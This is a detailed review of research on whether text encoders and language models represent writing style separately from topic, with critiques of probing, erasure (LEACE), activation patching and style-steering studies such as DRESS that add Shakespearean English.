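The researchers did this once with the French originals and once with published English translations, which made 584 texts in all. They then embedded each text with each of twelve encoders.

To check that the encoders could distinguish the four groups, Icard and colleagues had an algorithm sort the texts in each language into four clusters without seeing the labels. They scored the result by averaging purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common group in their cluster, and normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing a text's cluster helps predict its group. Both measures run from 0 to 1. With the embeddings reduced to two principal components, the scores ranged from 0.39 to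 0.85 in French and from 0.47 to 0.78 in English.

An encoder that captured only topic would score about 0.5, because it would separate the bus story from the news but divide each at random. About half of each cluster would then belong to its most common group, and the clusters would provide one of the two bits needed to identify a text's group. Eleven of the twelve encoders scored above 0.5 in each language, some only barely, so most probably captured something besides topic. It may not have been style, though. Wherever two groups share their stories, a human wrote one group and GPT-4o wrote the other, so an encoder could also separate them by length or by signs of machine writing.

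### How far the texts spread out

The main measure in the study is dispersion, the average distance between a group's texts and the group's centre:

dispersion = (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ − c‖

Here N is the number of texts, vᵢ is the position of text i, and c is the average position. Four texts at the corners of a square with sides of length 2 have a dispersion of 1.41.

If style affects the embeddings, a group with many styles should be more spread out than a group with one, and the same goes for topic. Icard and colleagues tested each prediction in two ways. They also predicted that topic would matter more, in which case Fénéon's originals (many stories, one style) should be more spread out than Queneau's (one story, many styles). The table shows how many of the twelve encoders went in the predicted direction:

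| Prediction | Compared within | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many stories spread out more than one | Many styles | 11 | 12 |
| Many stories spread out more than one | One style | 12 | 11 |
| Many styles spread out more than one | One story | 8 | 5 |
| Many styles spread out more than one | Many stories | 12 | 12 |
| Fénéon spreads out more than Queneau | – | 9 | 11 |

Varying the topic increased dispersion in 46 of 48 tests, and varying the style increased it in 37 of 48. Topic had a larger effect than style in 20 of 24 direct comparisons. Style had the larger effect in both languages for only one encoder, xlm-roberta-large.

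Unexpectedly, seven encoders placed the English versions of the bus story closer together when they were in Queneau's many styles than when they were all in Fénéon's. Icard and colleagues suggest that translation weakened the features of style that encoders respond to. But that should shrink the difference rather than reverse it, and the reversal was statistically significant for six of the seven encoders. Another possible explanation is the length limit in the prompts. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep its English versions of the bus story under 30 words, but set no limit in French. A version that short has to omit most of the story, and GPT-4o may have omitted different details each time, so that its versions differed in content.

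GPT-4o's habits could also have affected the results. Language models' rewrites tend to resemble one another, which should make the machine-written groups more compact. This would favour the prediction about style for the bus story, where GPT-4o wrote the single-style group, but work against it for the news items, where GPT-4o wrote the group with many styles. The news-item results for all twelve encoders were still in the predicted direction in both languages, so they are the study's best evidence that style affects distance. However, GPT-4o had a text by Queneau to copy for each item, and if it copied the length as well as the style, differences in length could have spread the items out.

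GPT-4o may not imitate novelists very well, either. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, the classifier matched 56% of GPT-4o's imitations to the intended author, compared with 76% of those by a Mistral model.

The direct comparison of topic with style avoids this problem because humans wrote both groups of texts. But it only compares Fénéon's range of subjects with Queneau's range of styles. Topic still accounted for more of the distance, even though Queneau's range is extreme and includes a sonnet and a telegram. However, his texts share an entire plot, not just a broad topic. News items that were all about burglaries might be much closer together than Fénéon's.

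### The size of the change matters

Results from other encoders also show that either style or content can account for more of the distance. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested a small encoder designed to represent meaning on 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. In one set, the original concerns charged particles moving near a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium, while the rewrite keeps magnesium but is much wordier. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of the sets. In a separate collection, it placed restyled versions of a text closer to the original than texts that differed in both content and style 99.87% of the time. A change of style therefore moved the embedding further than a change to one fact, but not as far as a change to the whole content.

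Length explains part of the first result. The rewrites averaged about five times as many words as the originals, and the near-copy's advantage was nearly twice as large over the rewrites that had grown most as over those that had grown least. But even when the rewrites had grown least, the encoder still placed the near-copy closer on average.

Whether style or topic accounts for more of the distance between whole novels also depends on which novels one compares. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) measured style by word counts and content by word embeddings. Literary fiction differed from genre fiction more in style (effect size 0.14) than in content (0.05). But science fiction, mystery and romance differed from one another more in content (0.29) than in style (0.16). Word counts also reflect content, so these figures only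 roughly separate style from content.

### Measuring distance on a map

A more serious problem is that Icard and colleagues measured dispersion only after compressing the encoders' vectors, which contain hundreds of numbers each, into a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method for plotting data. UMAP is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours, but it can badly distort how spread out a group is. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) simulated two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, and UMAP plotted them at about the same size.

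Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend UMAP in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, showing that its maps of cell data preserve neighbourhoods and clusters well. But they recommend against basing quantitative analysis on these maps, because the distances are unreliable.

Icard and colleagues averaged their results over 30 maps with different random seeds, which reduces noise but doesn't remove a consistent distortion. They focused on two-dimensional maps because these supported their hypotheses most strongly, though maps with five and ten dimensions gave similar but weaker results. Computing the same distances from the full vectors would be easy and much more convincing.

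The maps also limit what we can learn about which features of style matter. Icard and colleagues compared the bus story in Queneau's styles with the bus story in Fénéon's, and correlated differences in dispersion with differences in eight kinds of features. In French, the highest correlation was 0.36, for measures of readability and vocabulary, which would explain about 13% of the variation. In English, none was stronger than 0.25. The encoders may respond to features the researchers didn't measure, or the maps may have obscured the relationship.

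The result also depends on the choice of encoders. Icard and colleagues picked theirs partly for high scores on a benchmark that mostly tests how well encoders match texts by meaning, which gave topic an advantage. *STEB* includes tasks that test whether texts cluster by author, register and other labels related to style. On these tasks, Rivera Soto and colleagues report that E5-large-v2, an encoder for meaning, scored 11 out of 100. The authorship encoder that Huertas-Tato and colleagues developed scored 26, and DeBERTa-v3-large, which was not trained for either style or similarity of meaning, scored 21. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a generative model, scored 4. The prominence of style in one encoder is therefore a poor guide to its prominence in another, or in the layers of a generative model.

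### Sampling many answers to one prompt

If topic normally dominates a generative model's activations, holding it nearly fixed should make style more prominent. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, tried this with four small open models. They used 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a thunderstorm hitting a quiet field, and sampled 30 answers to each with fairly random word choice. For each answer, they averaged the activations in the model's second-to-last layer over all tokens. For each prompt, they then computed the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most (the first two principal components).

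To interpret a direction, the researchers steered the model both ways along it and prompted another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to name the main difference in style between the two resulting texts in one word. When the prompt was to write a message celebrating a project launch, steering one way produced a message that began "Hey Team!", and steering the other way produced "Greetings esteemed colleagues". Llama's label for this direction was "Formality".

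Eight people separately listed the style controls they wanted for each prompt, about four per person. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched something people had asked for (the method's precision). The labels covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests for a prompt (its macro-recall). The highest possible macro-recall was 51.7%, because two labels can't cover four requests.

Mallavarapu and Gu compared this with a text-only baseline, which applied the same analysis to all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings of the 30 answers. Its precision was 38.4% and its macro-recall 21.2%, and its directions mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The researchers conclude that Qwen's activations capture abstractions that surface text can't provide. But all-mpnet-base-v2 is designed to encode meaning, and it scored only 8 on *STEB*'s clustering tasks. The baseline was also at a disadvantage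 because an encoder can't generate steered texts, so Llama presumably had to label ordinary answers instead of exaggerated ones. A style encoder, or simple counts of function words and punctuation, would be a fairer test of what the activations add.

Answers to the same prompt can also differ in topic. One prompt asked for an argument between a historical scientist and a sceptical assistant about a new discovery. Some answers could have been about Galileo's telescope and others about Marie Curie's radium, and that difference might well be among the largest in the activations. Llama was instructed not to name the subject matter, so it would have given a style label even to a direction that captured this difference.

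Participants also rated how well each label fitted the steered texts, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is good evidence that the labels describe what steering does, but weaker evidence about how the original 30 answers differed, since adding a direction that separates long answers from short ones might also make the model's output more formal. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they didn't control for length or formatting.

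The precision also depends on what counts as a match. Mallavarapu and Gu accepted any label whose cosine similarity to a request was at least 0.65, using all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings, so that "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In one run, precision was 62.5% under this rule, but only 25% of the labels matched a request exactly. They don't report how well guessing would do. Eight people made about four requests each, so for most prompts someone probably asked for something like formality, and a judge that always answered "Formality" might score quite well.

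Even so, the contrast with *STEB* suggests that style is present but usually smaller than topic. In *STEB*, texts hardly clustered by style in Qwen3.5-4B-Base when their subjects varied freely, whereas style seems to be among the largest differences in Qwen3.5-4B's activations when the prompt is fixed. But the two studies used different vectors, one from the last token and the other averaged over the whole answer, which could also explain the contrast.

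The method worked about as well on Qwen2.5-3B and moderately well on Llama 3.2 3B, but precision fell to 35.3% on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. According to Mallavarapu and Gu, DeepSeek's answers differed most in structure and formatting. They suggest that its style may lie in smaller components, which they didn't examine. A probe might still detect style accurately from DeepSeek's activations.

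## Does a model use the style information that a probe can read?

A probe can read things from a model's activations that the model never uses. Probes can read simple style features about equally well from all the text encoders trained to recognise authors, yet some of these encoders find the right authors four times as often as others. Generative models seem to use some style information, but nobody appears to have run the most direct test on Shakespearean English.

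### Why readable information may be idle

A transformer's later layers don't have to use everything in the residual stream. Training penalises wrong predictions but not unused information, so that information can remain until the final layer. Alternatively, the model may have used the information in a layer before the one where the probe reads it.

A model may not use information that a probe can read. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, even in sequences unlike the training data, but deleting this information from the activations had almost no effect on what the models did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count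 there. A researcher therefore has to change the activations and observe the output to learn what a model uses.

### Swapping activations between texts

One way to test whether a model uses information in its activations is activation patching, which copies activations from one text into the model's run on another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* illustrates it with OLMo-2-13B, a generative model. In one prompt the linguist will see the student, and in the other the actor will. Both prompts end with "the student will be seen by the", so the next word should be "linguist" in the first and "actor" in the second. While the model runs on the actor prompt, the researchers replace one token's vector at one layer with the matching vector from the linguist prompt. If the model now predicts "linguist", that vector carried the information that decides the answer. The patch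 worked at the word "actor" in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

Researchers often report how far a patch moves some score s, such as the probability of "linguist":

recovery = (s_patched − s_original) / (s_source − s_original)

This is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the score reaches its value on the source text. It becomes erratic when the two texts have nearly the same score before the patch.

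Patching works well for the linguist and actor prompts because they differ in one word. A patch copies everything in a vector, so patching from Romeo's question into a sentence on another topic would move content along with style. A paraphrase would avoid this, but its tokens rarely line up with the original's.

### Erasing a direction

Instead of swapping whole vectors, one can remove a single property and measure what the model loses. To remove the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v, one subtracts its projection:

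h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Erasing v leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, so the result depends on the choice of v. In the imaginary collection, a modern wedding text sits at (0, 0), Shakespearean style adds (1, 0) and war adds (1, 1). The difference between the two styles' averages is (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves only the second number, which is 0 for weddings and 1 for war, so it removes the style and keeps the topic.

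The probe that separated these styles perfectly had weights (1, −1). If we erase that direction instead, the modern texts stay at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the Shakespearean ones move to (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). A new probe could still label three of the four texts correctly.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove such leftovers. The method trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. In the imaginary collection, a second round would erase (1, 1) and leave no information, not even about the topic. Real activations have far more dimensions, but the method can still remove hundreds of directions.

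This much damage is usually unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in averages hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the other relations between words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why: linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. For two styles, it reduces to:

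h′ = h − (w · (h − μ)) d

Here μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the styles' averages, and w is a set of probe weights that allows for correlations among the activations, scaled so that w · d = 1. LEACE measures style with w but removes it along d. In the imaginary collection, w is (1, −1) and d is (1, 0). Both wedding texts end up at (0.5, 0) and both war texts at (1.5, 1), and no text moves by more than 0.5.

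Two styles can have equal average representations over a whole collection and still differ within each topic. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing style across the collection from erasing it within each topic. If Shakespearean style shifts war texts one way and love texts another, erasing the average shift leaves some style readable among the war texts alone. LEACE also doesn't protect against nonlinear readouts, which later layers of a transformer could apply.

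### What models lose without parts of speech

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on. They erased each property from the vectors that BERT uses to predict words, then checked how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Three of their six properties show the contrast:

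| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing it | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could clearly read the two phrase properties, for which always guessing the most common label would be right about 59% of the time, but BERT predicted words just as well after the researchers erased them. BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test. When the researchers hid those words, erasing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one point from 57.7%, while erasing part of speech lowered it from 57.0% to 33.3%.

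Erasing a property from one layer only tests whether later layers depend on it, so the test would miss a property that the model uses earlier. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The *LEACE* experiments avoid this limitation by erasing part of speech at every layer of several generative models. Because erasing something at one layer changes what the next layer receives, the researchers fit the eraser to the first layer, apply it, run the altered activations through to the next layer, and repeat. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Using only the cruder method would greatly overestimate how much LLaMA relies on part of speech.

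### Equally readable, four times as useful

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, ask the same question about style. They trained copies of ModernBERT, a text encoder with 149 million parameters, to recognise authors. Each copy learned from the same scholarly texts, with the kind of loss that other authorship encoders use. Matching passages came from different papers by the same team of authors, and non-matching passages came from other teams in the same field, so shared vocabulary was a poor clue to authorship.

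The copies differ in how they compare two passages. Mean pooling averages each passage's token vectors and takes the cosine between the averages. Late interaction skips the averaging. It finds each token's closest match in the other passage and adds up the cosines:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, pⱼ)

Here aᵢ and pⱼ are the token vectors of the two passages. Suppose one passage has the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.5, 0.5) twice. Their averages are identical, so mean pooling gives them a cosine of 1, the maximum. Late interaction gives them 1.41, whereas it gives 2 for the first passage and an exact copy of it. A third version of the encoder applies late interaction to averages of two neighbouring token vectors.

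The researchers then trained linear probes to predict simple features of style from each layer. They report R², the share of a feature's variance that the probe predicts. As a control, they used E5, a search encoder with no authorship training. Recall@20 is the share of correct passages that appear among the first 20 results:

| Encoder | Recall@20 | Best R², mean word length | Best R², frequency of "the" | Best R², full stops |
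|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.575 | 0.496 | 0.493 |
| Late interaction | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.496 | 0.468 |
| Late interaction, token pairs | 0.497 | 0.579 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| E5 | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.496 | 0.479 |

(The probes for mean pooling used a variant that first combines several layers, which earlier work found to perform only slightly better.)

Late interaction found four times as many correct passages as mean pooling, but the features were no easier to read from its activations. E5, which wasn't trained to find authors, did slightly better at it than mean pooling. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that authorship training didn't create these features, and that the encoders differ mainly in how well they can use them.

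The first half of this conclusion is convincing for the features the researchers tested. But word length and the frequency of "the" are crude measures that would probably survive in almost any average of token vectors. The encoders could still differ in subtler habits of phrasing, and the researchers don't claim that the full activations are equivalent. The comparison also doesn't show that late interaction uses word length, since all four encoders might ignore it.

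### The layer where authorship appears

To find where each encoder assembles information about authorship, Kulumba and colleagues patched activations in sets of three passages: an anchor, a match by the same team, and a decoy by another team. They ran the decoy through the encoder, replaced its vectors at one layer with those of the match, and then ran the remaining layers. Their main measure, rank recovery, is the share of sets in which the encoder ranks the match above the decoy after the patch, where 0.5 is chance. They used only sets that the encoder had ranked correctly without patching.

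The 148 sets fall into three tiers. In tier A, the decoy comes from the anchor's field but shares no authors with it. In tier B, the decoy shares at least one author with the anchor, which makes the task much harder. In tier C, the decoy comes from the anchor's field and the match comes from a different one, so topic favours the wrong answer.

Before any patching, late interaction ranked 4% of the tier C sets incorrectly, and mean pooling ranked 12.5% incorrectly. Neither method could have done this well by matching topics, but a team's habits other than writing style, such as whom it cites, could have helped.

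With mean pooling, rank recovery passed chance at about layer 9, exceeded 0.75 at layer 10 and was nearly perfect by layer 13. With late interaction, it stayed below chance until about layer 15, exceeded 0.75 at layer 16 and reached 0.90 by layer 20. The version with token pairs exceeded 0.75 at layer 15. The gap of about six layers between mean pooling and late interaction appeared in all three tiers.

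Kulumba and colleagues had predicted this order from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each vector. In a passage of m tokens, mean pooling gives every token's final vector the same gradient, scaled by 1/m, whether the token is a revealing semicolon or an uninformative noun. The encoder has to arrange its vectors early enough that information about authorship survives the averaging. Late interaction gives gradients only to tokens that were the closest match for some other token, so training can keep refining individual tokens in the later layers.

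The argument is plausible but loose. The gradients are equal only for the final vectors, because attention can pass different amounts of gradient back to different tokens in earlier layers. The argument also predicts only which encoder should come first, not at which layer, and many theories could correctly predict the order of two encoders.

Snapshots from training give it some further support. With mean pooling, the rise in recovery started in the top layers and moved down, reaching layer 15 by step 3,000 and layer 9 by the end of training. With late interaction, recovery briefly spiked at layers 5 to 10 around step 1,500. The researchers think the encoder was matching exact words at that point and stopped doing so as the decoys got harder.

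The layer numbers in the patching results are hard to interpret without knowing which vectors the researchers replaced. If they replaced all of the decoy's vectors at one layer, the later layers would receive almost exactly what they receive from the match, so recovery should be nearly complete whichever layer they patch. Instead, they report recovery of only 0.3 to 0.4 for late interaction at layers 3 to 12. They may have replaced only some of the vectors, but their description doesn't mention this.

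Even a flawless patch would show only that a layer's activations are enough to restore the right ranking, not that the encoder needs the stylistic features in them. The test sets come from only ten teams, and a paper with several authors may mix several styles. The results come from encoders trained to recognise authors, not from generative models.

### Does style affect what generative models write?

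In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested how the register of a prompt affects the response. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version had features that linguists associate with women's speech, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. Across four models, the direct versions tended to get more sophisticated responses, and GPT-4's responses to them were also more formal. A prompt's formality predicted at most 3.7% of the variation in the responses' formality, so the models weren't simply imitating the prompt's formality.

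This shows that something about the wording matters, but the rewrites may have changed more than register. One direct prompt reads "Compose an email", while its counterpart begins "Let's compose an email together". The second is a slightly different request, and the model responded sensibly by offering to help and suggesting a structure.

A probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct distinguished the two versions with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field then patched the model, replacing one version's activations with the other's one layer at a time, and measured the change in its predictions as KL divergence. The changes were largest in layers 0 to 7, at around 6.5. If the model had given the next word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 6.5 would mean that the patch cut that probability to about 0.15%. Predictions for two versions of the same request shouldn't differ that much, so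 the patch may simply have disrupted the model. Patching between two prompts in the same register would have tested this, but the researchers report no such control.

They also told the model to sign off with a man's or woman's name. A probe could read the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, but the name had no significant effect on the responses. We can't tell from this whether Llama ignored the information, because the responses seem to have come from GPT-4 and the activations from Llama.

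Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) came closer to erasing Shakespearean style in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*. They found neurons, the individual units in each layer's small network, that were strongly active on Shakespeare's lines but not on the modern paraphrases, and switched them off while Llama-3 8B translated Shakespeare into modern English. This raised the share of translations that a classifier accepted as modern from 63.8% to 68.4%. When the model translated in the other direction, switching off the "modern" neurons raised the share accepted as Shakespearean only from 43.8% to 44.7%.

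The small gain in one direction suggests that some of these neurons push the model towards archaic wording. In similar tests on formality and politeness, switching off neurons for the style the model was supposed to produce made it less successful at producing that style, as one would expect if those neurons affect style. But the text became less fluent whichever neurons the researchers switched off, and they report no control with random neurons.

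In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) switched off 50 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that distinguish Melville's prose from GPT-4's imitations. Surprisingly, this raised a score for literary style from 0.79 to nearly 1. The result is too unreliable to support any conclusion, because the test used only three prompts and the paper gives the largest difference in a neuron's activity as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

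The closest thing to a proper erasure test concerns the polished style that many people recognise as AI writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with their versions from before chat training. They found a direction that separates the two and removed it while the chat models wrote. Software was then much less likely to identify the text as machine-written for most of the 11 models, though a few hardly changed. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The models mostly kept to their topics, but their writing became somewhat less fluent and relevant.

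The random control makes this the best evidence that a direction related to style affects what a generative model writes. But the direction comes from a difference between two models, not between two styles that one model reads. It also isn't purely stylistic, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes some of what makes the chat models' writing good.

### An experiment with Shakespeare

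Nobody seems to have erased the Shakespearean direction from a generative model and measured how well the model then predicts Shakespeare. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, using LEACE to erase the direction and the paired lines in Xu and colleagues' corpus. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) compares a model's perplexity, the exponential of its average prediction loss, on historical Italian sentences and modernised versions of the same sentences. An erasure experiment could make the same comparison on the paired lines, before and after the erasure.

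The researcher would fit LEACE on some plays, one layer after another, and test the model on others, preferably by playwrights whose lines it is unlikely to have memorised. Erasing random directions would show how much damage any erasure does. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would also help, in case the tokenizer splits archaic words into more pieces.

LEACE moves both styles to a common average, so a model that uses the direction should get worse at predicting both versions. It should give "art" a lower probability in Shakespeare's lines and a higher one in the modern ones. Suppose the loss per character rises by 0.10 on Shakespeare and 0.04 on the paraphrases, while random erasure raises each by 0.01. The model would then be using something in that direction.

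To find out whether the model uses style apart from content, the researcher would have to look at individual words. If the direction contains only style, erasing it should mainly make the model worse at predicting words that differ between the versions, such as "hence", and have little effect on words they share, such as "father". If "father" became equally hard to predict, the erasure would have removed content too.

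Finding no damage would be harder to interpret, because the model might use style in a form that the direction misses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something like this with a probe for whether statements are true. The researchers split the model's activations into many learned components and switched some of them off. Switching off components chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the components that best matched the probe.

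The model could also predict "art" directly from "thou". Erasing one direction removes the average difference between the model's representations of Shakespearean and modern lines, but its representations of "thou" and "you" still differ. If the model still predicted "art" after "thou" but no longer predicted "hath" a few lines later, it would be using the erased direction to represent the period in general and individual words to make predictions like "art".

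## Can Shakespearean style be added without changing what is said?

Researchers can make a small open model answer questions in mock-Shakespearean English by adding a vector to its activations, and the answers usually stay on the subject. But the details often change, and no experiment has measured how much of that change comes from the style and how much from disturbing the model. The best evidence that a style can change while most of the content survives comes from making the wording of summaries simpler or more complex.

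### Adding a direction

To steer a model, a researcher takes a style direction v, the average activation of styled texts minus that of plain ones, and adds a multiple of it to the activations at one or more layers while the model writes:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ is the strength. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it away from the style. In the imaginary crossed collection, v was (2, 0). At a strength of 1, a modern war text at (0, 0) moves to (2, 0), the average for Shakespearean war texts. At a strength of 3, it moves to (6, 0), where there are no texts. The later layers were not trained on activations like that, so their output may be nonsense.

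Strengths from different studies are hard to compare, partly because additions at different layers accumulate in the residual stream. If a researcher adds v at three consecutive layers with a strength of 1, the activations could shift by about three times the average difference between the styles.

### What Alpaca wrote

Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B in this way at layers 18 to 20, where their probes had worked well. They used 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 open ones that asked for an opinion or a description. For sentiment and emotion, they scored the answers with existing classifiers. Steering shifted the scores as intended on the open prompts but hardly at all on the factual ones. The researchers find this reassuring, but short factual answers contain little sentiment for a classifier to detect, and they don't report whether the answers stayed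 correct.

They give no scores for Shakespeare, only one example, in which they asked Alpaca to define happiness. When steered towards modern English at a strength of 0.8, it described contentment, joy and satisfaction in life. When steered towards Shakespeare at 1.6, it described a state in which the soul is "freed from the bondage of sorrow" and commends itself to the Lord. The second answer does sound old, but it is closer to the style of a prayer book than a play.

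The content also changed, since the modern answer doesn't mention God or the soul. The reviews were an obvious source of the delicious breakfast that the restaurant-review direction added to a family's day. The Shakespeare corpus is a less obvious source of religion, because the paraphrases should mention God about as often as the originals do. Perhaps Alpaca had learned that old-fashioned English is often religious. If so, even a perfect style direction would add some content, because the model would write what people usually wrote in that style.

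Steering too strongly sometimes produced nonsense. When Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca towards sadness at a strength of 1 and asked it to describe a fictional character, it began a sentence about an elderly woman and then kept repeating "sadly". Nonsense was most common with the vectors they had trained to reproduce specific lines. They found no generally safe strength, because the limit depended on the prompt and the style. They suspect the limit is lower for modern English because Alpaca already writes in a similar style. This makes sense, because pushing modern English further in the modern direction would soon make it unlike any real text.

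### How DRESS looks for the style

In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed DRESS, a more elaborate method meant to add a style without changing the meaning. They tested it mainly on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open chat model from Alibaba.

DRESS learns Shakespearean style from pairs of answers, one Shakespearean and one in modern English. About 2,000 pairs come from exchanges in Shakespeare's plays, with one character's line treated as a question and the next character's as the answer, which GPT-4 rewrote in modern English. For about 2,000 more, GPT-4 rewrote ordinary chatbot answers in Shakespearean style. Some of the rewrites changed the content. A travel budget of $2000 became "two thousand crowns". In *King Lear*, Oswald says he is out of breath, and Kent replies that this is no wonder, since he has "so bestir'd" his valour. GPT-4's version, "No wonder you've been acting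 so brave", no longer explains the breathlessness. The lines from the plays also keep old spellings such as "haue", so DRESS learns spelling as part of the style.

Ma and colleagues next chose which attention heads to edit. Qwen has 1,600 heads, and each outputs a vector of 128 numbers for every token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell Shakespearean answers from plain ones using the vector at the last token. They kept the 64 heads with the most accurate probes, reasoning that editing only those would preserve what the other heads do. But a head with an accurate probe may carry content as well as style.

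They then looked for the main directions of style within each chosen head. For every pair i, they subtracted the plain answer's vector from the Shakespearean one's to get a difference δᵢ. Singular value decomposition finds the direction v₁ of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ (δᵢ · v₁)²

It then finds the best direction at right angles to v₁, and so on. Ma and colleagues kept the first 16 of the 128 directions and treated the rest as noise.

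Suppose that Shakespearean style shifts a war text by (2, 0) and a love text by (1, 1). The first direction is about (0.97, 0.23), and it accounts for 87% of the total squared length of the two shifts. A researcher who kept only this direction would lose the other 13%, which reflects a real difference in the style between war and love. The method can also keep things that aren't style. It ranks directions by the size of the differences, so if GPT-4 consistently made its Shakespearean answers longer, length could easily be among the 16 directions.

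Finally, DRESS sets a separate strength for each direction and each token:

αᵢ = λ (1 + γᵢ) βᵢ

Here βᵢ is the average difference between the styles along vᵢ, and λ is the overall strength, which Ma and colleagues set to 3. γᵢ is the cosine between vᵢ and the gap from the current activation to the Shakespearean average. If βᵢ is 0.5, an activation that falls short of that average might have a γᵢ of 0.4 and get a push of 2.1, while one that has overshot it might have a γᵢ of −0.4 and get a push of only 0.9.

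This works only if vᵢ points towards the Shakespearean side. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, and with the wrong sign the formula makes the largest adjustments to the tokens that need the least. Ma and colleagues don't describe a step to prevent this.

### How well DRESS worked

Ma and colleagues tested DRESS on 400 new questions, half from the plays and half ordinary. The style score is the share of answers that a classifier labeled Shakespearean. The meaning score is the average cosine similarity between an encoder's embeddings of the steered and unsteered answers. The fluency score is 1 / (1 + log perplexity), with perplexity computed using the unsteered model. GPT-4 also rated each answer out of 10.

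| Method | Style | Meaning | Fluency | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with three example lines | 98.0% | 69.9% | 37.8% | 8.58 |
| Average difference, added at six layers | 94.5% | 71.5% | 35.3% | 8.26 |
| One direction in each selected head | 99.5% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 8.60 |
| DRESS with fixed strengths | 99.0% | 71.2% | 38.2% | 8.63 |
| DRESS | 99.5% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 8.85 |

DRESS did best or tied for best on every measure, but its lead over the simpler methods was modest. On Llama-3-8B, its meaning score was 75.0%, compared with 73.2% for one direction per head and 69.1% for prompting.

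The style scores are too close to 100% to separate the methods. The classifier was trained on the same kind of pairs as DRESS, so it may rate any answer with a few archaic words as Shakespearean. Many of the DRESS answers in the paper open with "Verily", which Shakespeare's characters rarely say. The unsteered model assigns low probability to archaic English, so an answer can get a higher fluency score by being less Shakespearean.

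The meaning score matters most here, but it is the hardest to interpret. Encoders for meaning also respond to style, so even a perfect Shakespearean translation of the unsteered answer would score below 100%. Because Ma and colleagues don't report the score for such a translation or for two unrelated answers, we can't tell whether 73% is nearly perfect or rather poor.

An embedding can also fail to reflect a change that matters to the reader. In one test question, the user asked the model to schedule a meeting with their boss for Monday at 2pm. With DRESS, Qwen kept the day and the hour but left out the boss and promised a meeting with "thy eminence", apparently the user. With one direction per head, the reply was worse, adding a tabernacle and "potations of wisdom".

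Steering beat prompting by much more on a second benchmark, which used the style of the 18th-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. On Llama-3-8B, prompting got the style right 39% of the time and DRESS 85%. Ma and colleagues think Llama had seen little text in this style. Shakespearean English is easy to request by name, so it may be a poor test of what steering adds.

### Are style and meaning at right angles?

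DRESS assumes that style and meaning are orthogonal directions in a model's activations, so that moving the activations along one doesn't change the other. Ma and colleagues infer this from the fact that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal, but they don't measure it.

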